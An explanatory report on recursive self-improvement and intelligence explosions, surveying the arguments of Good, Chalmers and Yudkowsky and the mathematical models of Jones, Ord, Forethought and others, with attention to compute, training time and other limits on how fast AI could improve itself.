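# Could advanced AI scale itself up? Recursive self-improvement and its assumptions about compute and deployment

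## The argument and what it takes for granted

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to make better AI, which then helps more. Some researchers expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capabilities that keeps getting faster because the systems doing the research keep getting better at it. The idea dates from the early 1960s, and for most of its history it was discussed mainly by philosophers and futurists. AI companies now use it to describe their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes the company handing a growing share of its AI development to its own model, Claude. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the end point would be a Claude that builds the next Claude without human involvement.

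The question matters for catastrophic risk mainly because of timing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand and respond. Ord also argues that a single misaligned system could corrupt every system after it. If progress has to wait for chips or power stations, people have more time to do safety research and to respond.

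Authors use both terms in different senses. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from AI doing a small part of the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains accelerate or die out. Anthropic uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor unaided. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies even more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which Ord doubts anyone in the field really expects. Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), applies it to any very fast progress that comes from AI improving AI. From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in Ord's broad sense, which implies neither full automation nor acceleration. It uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid, accelerating rise in capabilities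 driven by AI's own research, which need not go to infinity.

"Accelerating" here means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that a quantity which doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is fast, but the percentage growth rate stays constant, so the growth is not accelerating in this sense. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep it going with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computers.

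### Good's machine and Chalmers's premises

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

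People often quote those sentences but seldom mention what Good wrote about money and equipment. Good estimated that an artificial brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. He doubted that funders would provide more than about £100 million, and expected trouble raising even that before the machine existed. He also considered the worry that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and replied that it could improve itself instead, "by acquiring new equipment". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already imagined people asking a machine to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Hardware was therefore part of the self-improvement loop from the start, but neither paper explains who would supply it once the machine was running.

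The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few lines into an explicit argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes three levels: AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters".

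The step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", meaning a way of building AI that people can easily improve. A learning algorithm probably qualifies. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron may not, since a more accurate copy is still the same brain. The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's, and it depends on the assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system can make a successor 10 per cent better than itself, capability grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after *n* generations, and a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5 per cent and then 2.5, the total gain approaches a limit of about 21 per cent.

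Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need the disputed notion of general intelligence. It can instead use any capacity, such as Chalmers's example of programming ability, if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that same capacity. Most current authors in effect do this by arguing about skill at AI research.

Defeaters are whatever stops a system from using its capacity to create better ones. Chalmers included disasters, unwillingness, deliberate prevention and limited resources, and dealt with resources in a few sentences. He wrote that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something such as energy, but that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, and that much the same was true of money. He thought that a lack of motivation, human or artificial, was the likelier obstacle. That may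 be right, but he did not investigate the resource limits. The phrase "absent defeaters" therefore covers nearly everything the argument assumes about computers, electricity and finance.

The argument also leaves the timing loose. Chalmers gets "soon after" by adding a premise that the successors run on much faster hardware. He also describes a companion argument, due to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machines design their own processors. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' working time. Once the researchers are machines, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … comes to four years for an infinite number of doublings. This sum counts only thinking time, not the time needed to manufacture each new processor. If every round also includes a fixed manufacturing delay, however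 short, the total becomes infinite. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time", and it matters for what follows.

### The argument in five premises

Restated for the present AI industry, the argument needs five premises.

1. An AI system matches the best human AI researchers.
2. Enough copies of the system can run at once to enlarge the research force greatly.
3. The research that these copies do yields better AI systems.
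4. The gains from research do not shrink faster than the research force grows.
5. No other input (chips, data, electricity, money, human permission) holds progress back.

If all five hold, capabilities rise at an accelerating pace. Good describes a machine that can do the research and the better machine that results, then moves directly to the conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object to this jump. They write that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop meets a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits the whole loop even when other inputs are plentiful.

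However good a system is, its price limits how many copies can be run. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable only when AI does it at least as well as human researchers and at an equal cost. A system that equalled a leading researcher but cost a thousand times a researcher's salary to run would satisfy the first premise but add almost nothing to the workforce.

Thorstad uses simple arithmetic to explain bottlenecks. If a computer program spends one-tenth of its running time on steps that nobody can speed up, the whole program will never run more than ten times faster, however fast the other steps become. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic applies it to organisations and reports that, once AI systems were producing much more of its code, the people who reviewed the code became the constraint.

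The argument also assumes that humans will permit the process, because governments and companies can stop it even if it is technically possible. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify.

A failed premise does not always defeat the argument. AI that falls short of the best researchers can still speed up research, and Anthropic thinks the industry is most likely heading for a period in which efficiency gains compound while people still choose research directions and judge results. The type of shortage also matters, because making more chips can end a chip shortage but won't help if the remaining ideas are too hard to find.

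### From one program to a whole company

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could rapidly improve its own capabilities. Yudkowsky's side shaped the popular image of the process. *Hard takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms" and compares this with reinvesting interest. If a bond's owner spends the interest, the total the bond pays out grows linearly, *y = mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the growth rate is proportional to the amount already there, *dy/dt = my*, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected that a mind that fed its improvements back into itself at every level would either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", with very little chance of a steady pace in between.

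This picture assumes that the necessary computers already exist. Yudkowsky held that hardware had already "run so far ahead of AI theory" that a midsize cluster, correctly programmed, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. On this view, only the right program was missing, so a program that improved itself would not need anyone to buy it more hardware. *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later treated the question as one of returns on reinvestment, and included more computing power among the things a system might invest in.

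In a comment on the 2008 post, one reader objected that an AI's working code would probably be short, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might hardly be able to reorganise. That describes today's systems well. A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, known as weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. The result is a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto computers and runs it. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but running each copy ties up chips and uses electricity. Making a model twice as good at research does not increase the number of chips available to run it.

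To get a better model, developers usually change the training program, the data or the amount of computation, and then train again. Employees and AI systems share this work. Anthropic reports that its staff set the goals and decide which problems are worth the effort, while AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) write code, run experiments and delegate work to other agents. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from a similar division of work and consider future systems that handle the entire development cycle. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" then refers to. The question is fair, because a company is using its staff, models, data centres and investors' money to improve its next product.

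The two pictures differ most in how long a round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky's program could in principle finish a round as quickly as it could rewrite itself. A company has to test the idea and then train the model, and Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. At that rate, the 49 steps of 10 per cent in the example above would take about twelve years. This is not a forecast, because real generations may bring larger gains and rounds may get shorter. But it shows that the pace of self-improvement depends heavily on the length of a round, which is not part of Good's argument.

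### Training, experiments and inference

"Compute" is the industry's word for computation and, loosely, for the machines that perform it. AI developers use it in three ways.

- **Training compute** creates a model.
- **Experimental compute** tries out research ideas before or alongside the final training run. A team might train two small models, one with a proposed change and one without, and compare them.
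- **Inference compute** runs finished models, whether for paying customers or for the company's own research.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, experimental compute and inference compute both help produce better algorithms. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that it takes less computation to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the next AI model is. If efficiency doubles, the same machines can train an AI model that would previously have needed twice as many.

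A company that fills its data centres with copies of an AI researcher has fewer chips for the experiments those copies would run, and perhaps for the customers who pay for the chips. The premise about copies and the premise about other inputs therefore depend on the same stock of chips, and an argument double-counts that stock if it assumes all of it is available for both.

### Three feedback loops

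The stock of chips can itself grow, and AI can help it to grow. Forethought separates three loops by what the AI improves:

- **Software.** AI develops better algorithms, training data and techniques for refining a model after its main training. The chief delay is the roughly three months of training; refinements to an existing model take much less.
- **Chip technology.** AI does the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Factories must then adopt the new technology and turn out a stock of new chips, which takes many months.
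- **Chip production.** AI and robots build and run more chip factories, with everything that this involves down to the mining of raw materials. The delay is years, because factories take years to build.

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, inside companies that can record their own work and train AI on it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments to test designs, and on know-how that specialists at other firms pass from master to apprentice. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has advanced slowly compared with AI.

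A software intelligence explosion would run on the first loop alone, with the stock of computers and the number of human researchers fixed. It could come most suddenly, but it also depends most on the fifth premise, since by definition no new chips arrive to relieve a shortage. The two hardware loops can relieve one, but they take longer and involve many more participants. Forethought expects that a software explosion would most probably begin in the United States and would concentrate power in whoever owns the chips and the algorithms, while one that also needed better chips would probably involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

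Progress could still accelerate even if the software loop is weak. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip design together are too weak to make progress accelerate, so AI must also take over chip production. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because factories take time to build, and becomes extremely fast only later.

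## Mathematical models of software that improves itself

A software intelligence explosion involves no new chips, so it can happen only if the amount of research AI does keeps growing faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists have compared the growth of research effort and difficulty in ordinary industries for decades. Most current models of self-improving software start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant through the twentieth century while the number of researchers multiplied.

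### The Jones equation

Let *A* stand for the level of a technology, which in the case of AI means algorithmic efficiency, and let *L* stand for the amount of research labour. Jones's equation gives the rate at which *A* rises:

*dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)*

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplication of effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is probably lower, because researchers working at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of progress.

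The exponent β (beta) describes how ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *δ L^λ A^(−β)*. For a team of fixed size, this rate falls as *A* rises whenever β is above zero. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate.

A team of fixed size therefore makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. Growth stays steady only if *L^λ* rises as fast as *A^β*, so the number of researchers has to keep growing. In Jones's account it keeps growing because better technology supports a larger population. At that steady rate, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *L*.

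This ratio is *r*, the returns to software research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same ratio in a form that companies could measure, as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every six months, *r* is 2.

### When the researchers run on the chips

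In Jones's equation, better technology leads to more researchers only slowly, through population. With automated research the link is immediate. If a copy of an AI researcher needs half as much computation as before, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Ord writes this as *L = CA*, where *C* is the amount of compute that the company devotes to research. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

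*dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)*

and the percentage growth rate becomes *δ C^λ A^(λ−β)*. With *C* fixed, the outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. The condition for acceleration is thus λ > β, which is the same as *r* = λ/β > 1.

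Here *r* always means λ/β, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ = β, but they usually differ otherwise. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

The step *L = CA* leaves out human researchers. It also assumes that every doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this second assumption by multiplying *r* by two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Theirs measure how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. Progress accelerates only if the product of all three numbers exceeds 1. The simple model in effect assumes that the two elasticities multiply to 1. If they multiply to 0.5, perhaps because the extra copies have too few chips for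 their experiments, *r* has to exceed 2.

### What values above and below 1 imply

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two such AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and a little over 1 month, and infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of AIs doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time.

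The same reasoning works for any value of *r*. Assuming λ = 1, so that nobody duplicates anyone's work, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers share it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.89 at *r* = 1.2 and 1.19 at *r* = 0.8. If the first doubling takes a month, the totals are as follows.

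| Gain in efficiency | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (3 doublings) | 2.7 months | 3 months | 3.6 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 6.3 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 8.3 months | 20 months | 164 months |
| Unlimited | 9.2 months | never | never |

The last row comes from the formula for a geometric series. When each term is 0.89 times the one before, the infinite sum is 1/(1 − 0.89), or about 9.2 with the unrounded ratio. If the ratio is 1.19 instead, the sum grows without limit, and a millionfold gain takes almost fourteen years.

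The columns hardly differ for the first few doublings. After an eightfold gain, an explosion is less than a month ahead of a fizzle, and real measurements of AI progress are much too rough to detect that reliably. A fizzle can also be fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that with *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. So for someone worried about the first year after full automation, the starting pace matters at least as much as *r*. Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* with hardware held fixed runs from about 0.5 to 2, which covers every column of the table.

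These calculations all assume that *r* stays the same however far efficiency rises. Eth and Davidson defend this assumption by analogy with experience curves, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a steady percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Transistors and solar panels have followed such curves for decades. But research is different from production, and Eth and Davidson admit that their analysis could be overturned if the assumption is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues let the elasticities change over time, so their condition shows whether progress is accelerating at a given moment but not how long the acceleration will last.

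### Ord's theorem about generation time

The infinity at 9.2 months depends on the idealisation that efficiency rises continuously, with each tiny improvement immediately helping with the next. Real development goes in rounds, and the gains from one round are available only once it is finished. Ord asks under what conditions development in rounds can still reach infinity by a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

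A singularity provably occurs if and only if the generation times (the lengths of the rounds) have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. If the gains have a finite sum, even infinitely many rounds cannot raise capability by more than that sum. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and their combined gains take capability past every level.

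Solomonoff's example, with rounds of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, meets both conditions because computing speed doubles each round. Now suppose no round can take less than three months. The rounds then last 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on, and there is no longer a singularity. Once rounds reach three months, speed still doubles every three months, a sixteenfold gain each year.

A singularity also requires rounds of improvement to shorten quickly enough, and this matters far more than how much each round achieves. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit. Ord shows that with this timing there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by an astronomically large factor. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely faster, a singularity occurs even when the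 *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability.

Growth can outpace any exponential without reaching a singularity. Suppose AI improves in rounds of fixed length, and each round adds the square of the current level of capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but every level is finite. In a continuous model, the same rule would make capability infinite at a fixed date. In equations like Jones's, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity, which has encouraged people to treat the two as the same. Ord concludes that acceleration without a singularity is the normal case once rounds take time. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, its growth would be accelerating, but this would not show that it was heading for infinity.

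Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity, but the theorem is useful in practice because it shows that the length of the shortest possible round is a central quantity. Ord expects growth to start at today's human-driven exponential rate and then accelerate as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as capability approached some ceiling. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training.

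The length of the shortest possible round matters more than whether such a limit exists. If each round brings a 10 per cent gain, three-month rounds produce a 46 per cent improvement in a year, while ten-day rounds produce a more than thirtyfold increase. Ord also warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, without further acceleration, could be dangerous because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

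### How much training runs slow the loop

For software, the longest unavoidable part of a round of improvement is usually the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could shorten these training runs. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training thirty times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of three to finish in about twenty days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Companies already choose the length of a run by weighing the price of computing against the value of finishing early, so companies would choose shorter runs if models went out of date within weeks.

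Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by writing better prompts, fine-tuning it briefly, or improving its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. Ord doubts that these methods could improve a model very much. Redesigning a scaffold may take seconds, but the improvements will probably soon run out if the model inside it stays the same.

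Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. The first estimate is the number of times efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. Ignoring retraining, the central guess is five, with a plausible range from two to more than ten. In the simple model with λ = 1, five corresponds to an *r* of 1.25. To double the pace of the whole cycle, however, a developer must also halve the length of the training run, which takes one more doubling of efficiency and raises the central guess to six.

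This is a small change. Each doubling now takes 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.87 times, and the whole series lasts about 20 per cent longer. Retraining lengthens the series more when acceleration would otherwise have been extreme. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling without retraining, it takes two with retraining, and the series lasts about 70 per cent longer.

The 20 per cent estimate assumes that automation arrives gradually and that companies shorten their training runs as it does. Forethought's second calculation assumes a sudden arrival, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025 and training runs still at their old length. Compute is then split equally between research and continual retraining. The table shows how many months the mathematical model takes to reach infinity.

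| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, initial run of 100 days | Retraining, initial run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Forethought concludes that a software explosion would be unlikely to take less than ten months, unless companies had already cut their training runs to a month or less or could make large gains without retraining. Training time is therefore a serious obstacle if automation comes as a surprise, but a modest one if companies have time to prepare.

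Both calculations depend on runs that can keep getting shorter. Forethought assumes that developers can spread a run over enough chips at once, and accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if they cannot. If runs have a minimum length, Ord's theorem rules out the infinities in the table, but the minimum might not matter for some time. When one doubling in six goes towards shorter runs, a run that starts at 100 days still lasts about a month after ten doublings and about ten days after twenty. A developer could therefore get a very large gain in efficiency without near-instant training. On this evidence, training time would probably delay a software explosion and make the most extreme versions less extreme, but it would not prevent one.

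### Thorstad's objections to the growth premise

Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have assumed far too much about growth. They hypothesize that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it: ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow progress, physical limits stop it, and intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it.

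Jones's equation can test the point about ideas more directly than the others. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling in 2014 took eighteen times as much research as one in 1971. Thorstad adds that even a slow decline becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

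In a self-improvement loop, though, the research force also compounds. Over those 43 years, transistors per chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. In Jones's equation, these figures give an *r* of about 5. Chips did get harder to improve, but the difficulty grew much more slowly than the chips improved. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. Moore's law therefore does not support the conclusion Thorstad draws from it. It does not show that *r* is above 1 for AI software either, and other fields have done much worse. Thorstad notes that a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

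The example also weakens the objection that the claim is extraordinary. Acceleration requires only that λ be larger than β, and at least one important industry seems to have met that condition for decades. It is extraordinary, though, to assume that the condition will keep holding while efficiency rises a thousandfold or more.

Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's evidence is stronger. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability produced the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on returns over the entire course of improvement, so measurements over a limited range can neither establish nor rule out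 a singularity. This also applies to Thorstad's histories of drugs and chips, which cover limited ranges in other fields. Measuring *r* is still useful because even a temporary acceleration could matter a great deal.

Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the growth rate of intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In Bostrom's explosive scenario, effort rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance falls in proportion to it, so growth depends on the square of intelligence. With λ = 1, this is Jones's equation with β set to zero, so past discoveries never make new ones harder in the sense that β measures. Bostrom justified the assumption by supposing that computing had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But effort was far from constant, given the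 eighteenfold rise in chip research. Thorstad is right about this, and the newer models all correct for it by allowing a β above zero.

The objection about bottlenecks applies to the basic equation because the equation treats all AI software as one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues split the software into two algorithms whose compute requirements add up, and let AI improve only one. If each initially uses half of the compute, even a perfect improvement to one can only double overall efficiency. Progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, which they call a growth spurt. The same happens when an algorithm is near its maximum efficiency. Code that already achieves 50 per cent of a chip's possible performance can at most double that performance.

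Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If they are right, a spurt of progress would end unless AI also became good at design. Thorstad's objection therefore holds for partial automation. It is weaker against AI that can do every kind of software research, although a shortage of chips could still limit such a system.

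Nobody disputes in principle that growth has physical limits. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued along the same curve. Population did grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Ord accepts that AI will level off too, and lists possible ceilings, including the information missing from the available training data and the best performance that any neural network could reach with a given amount of compute.

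But progress can accelerate a long way before reaching a ceiling, so to rule out an explosion, Thorstad would have to show that the ceiling is close. Most of the evidence offered concerns hardware, such as transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, but the argument for a software explosion already assumes that hardware stays fixed. For software, Thorstad raises the fair question of whether current algorithms are already near the best possible, which might leave little to gain, but gives no evidence that they are.

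### Efficiency is not intelligence

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns what the models measure. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

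Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord points out that an Elo score in chess is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured by the odds of winning, so progress that is linear in Elo points is exponential in the odds. He does not claim to know which scale is right for intelligence, and finds no agreement on what such a scale should measure.

The models avoid the difficulty by leaving out intelligence. In *L = CA*, greater efficiency means more copies of the same researcher on the same chips. Ord therefore says that they describe an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a "labour explosion". Thorstad's objection does not apply to this loop, which works even if no copy ever gets smarter. But a thousandfold gain in efficiency, which gives a company a thousand times as many AI researchers, speeds up progress only about 32 times if λ is 0.5. Ord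 regards the models as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. That seems reasonable, but the models barely address the best-known part of Good's argument, the rise in intelligence itself.

The number of copies of a model that a company can run depends on the computation needed to run it, but Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed to train it. Eth and Davidson assume that the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates. They cite an OpenAI study of image recognition in which the computation needed to run a system halved every 15 months and the computation needed to train one halved every 16. This gives their assumption some support, but it comes from one field and an older generation of AI.

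The feedback loop also needs only certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from broad ones that make AI valuable across the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, for instance if AI could become superhuman at optimising code without new data but needed new data for most other work. Ord describes a similar possibility. Recent progress has relied heavily on training with tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and even unlimited computation might not produce a system that is capable at tasks that can't be marked this way.

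Some popular measures of AI progress could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. The research organisation METR, for example, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord compares this to a machine's average running time between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. An AI system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be worse than a person at learning on the job or coming up with new ideas.

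## Models in which compute, data or human work sets the limit

The simplest equations for self-improving software have one input, research labour, and every gain in efficiency supplies more of it. But AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, data to train models, and people to do the work AI still does badly. If any of these stays scarce while AI labour multiplies, progress may stall even when *r* is above 1. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists several shortages that could make an acceleration fade, but does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

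### Why ideas need experiments

Researchers usually have to test a change to an AI model to find out whether it helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

A million AI researchers sharing one company's data centres could therefore design far more experiments than they could run. At first they would make better use of the machines by choosing experiments more carefully. Once they could choose no better, the pace of progress would depend on how many experiments they could run. Ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement would need more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed set of computers would slow down. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, warns that Epoch AI's own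 simple model, in which labour alone drives progress, overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter and better software does not greatly reduce the computing power they need.

### The ceiling on progress

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function. Let *K* be experimental compute and *L* research labour. The effective research effort is

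*F = [w K^ρ + (1 − w) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

The weight of compute, *w*, is between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but not if σ is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *F = K^w L^(1−w)*.

The ceiling is the value that *F* approaches as *L* grows and *K* stays fixed. Both inputs are set to 1 at today's levels, so *F* also starts at 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L^ρ* shrinks as *L* rises. If ρ is −0.2, for example, *L^ρ* falls to 0.25 when labour grows a thousandfold and to 0.06 when it grows a millionfold. As the labour term approaches zero, *F* approaches *w^(1/ρ)*, where *w* is the weight on compute. If that weight is one half, the greatest possible speed-up is 0.5^(1/ρ).

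Tom Davidson applies this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where *F* is the pace of software progress. The table shows that pace as a multiple of today's.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
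| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Economists' estimates of σ in other industries imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI, in a post that Davidson quotes, used 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling between 5 and 6 times today's pace.

The ceiling also depends on the weight of compute, which nobody knows well. Ryan Greenblatt, in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, guesses that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower. If σ is 1, that implies a weight of 0.4. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use about two-thirds. With σ at 0.83, raising the weight from 0.4 to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 98 times today's pace to 8 times.

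A ceiling on research effort also means acceleration cannot last. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace *L* with *F* in the Jones equation and work out when software progress becomes explosive. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar *r* > 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, so *r* must be above 2 when compute has half the weight and above 3 when it has two-thirds. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, which would mean each discovery makes the next easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any AI.

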